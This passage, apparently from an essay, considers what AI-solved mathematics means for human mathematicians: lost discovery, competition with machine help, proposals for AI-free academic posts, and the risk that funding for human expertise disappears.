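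Duminil-Copin and Strogatz have lost the chance to discover something new and share it with others, and neither understanding nor play replaces that. People will still be able to make discoveries in areas that machines have not reached, and Baker says he has dozens of problems that public models can't solve. He adds that there will always be some that even the best AI cannot solve, which follows from a theorem of Gödel's. People may not be able to solve those either, though. They can also take part in mathematics without contributing to it. The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre, on turning 100 in September, spoke of the pleasure of watching mathematics move forward, though it may be easier to be content with watching after a career like his.

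Young mathematicians would also find it hard to treat their work as a game, because it matters who finishes first. Someone doing a crossword can ignore the answers, but if Buzzard's student ignored ChatGPT, a rival might use it and finish sooner. Go players solved this problem by banning programs during matches, and one mathematician, Weinreich, has proposed something similar, with university posts set aside for people who avoid AI. That might work for competitions, but it would be harder in mathematics, because engineers and physicists need the results and will use them whether a person or a machine found them. *Math after AI* also asks whether an AI-free paper could cite a theorem that a machine had proved, and the answer isn't clear.

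Nobody in Suits's utopia needs a salary, but in 2026 somebody has to pay for the ten or so years of training it takes to understand a modern proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto gave a talk at OpenAI in August called "The End of Mathematics". In his worst case, machines produce so much research that there is little incentive to employ human experts, and their expertise disappears. He thinks this is unlikely. But it could happen even if everyone agreed that human understanding was the point of mathematics, unless universities began to pay people for understanding mathematics.
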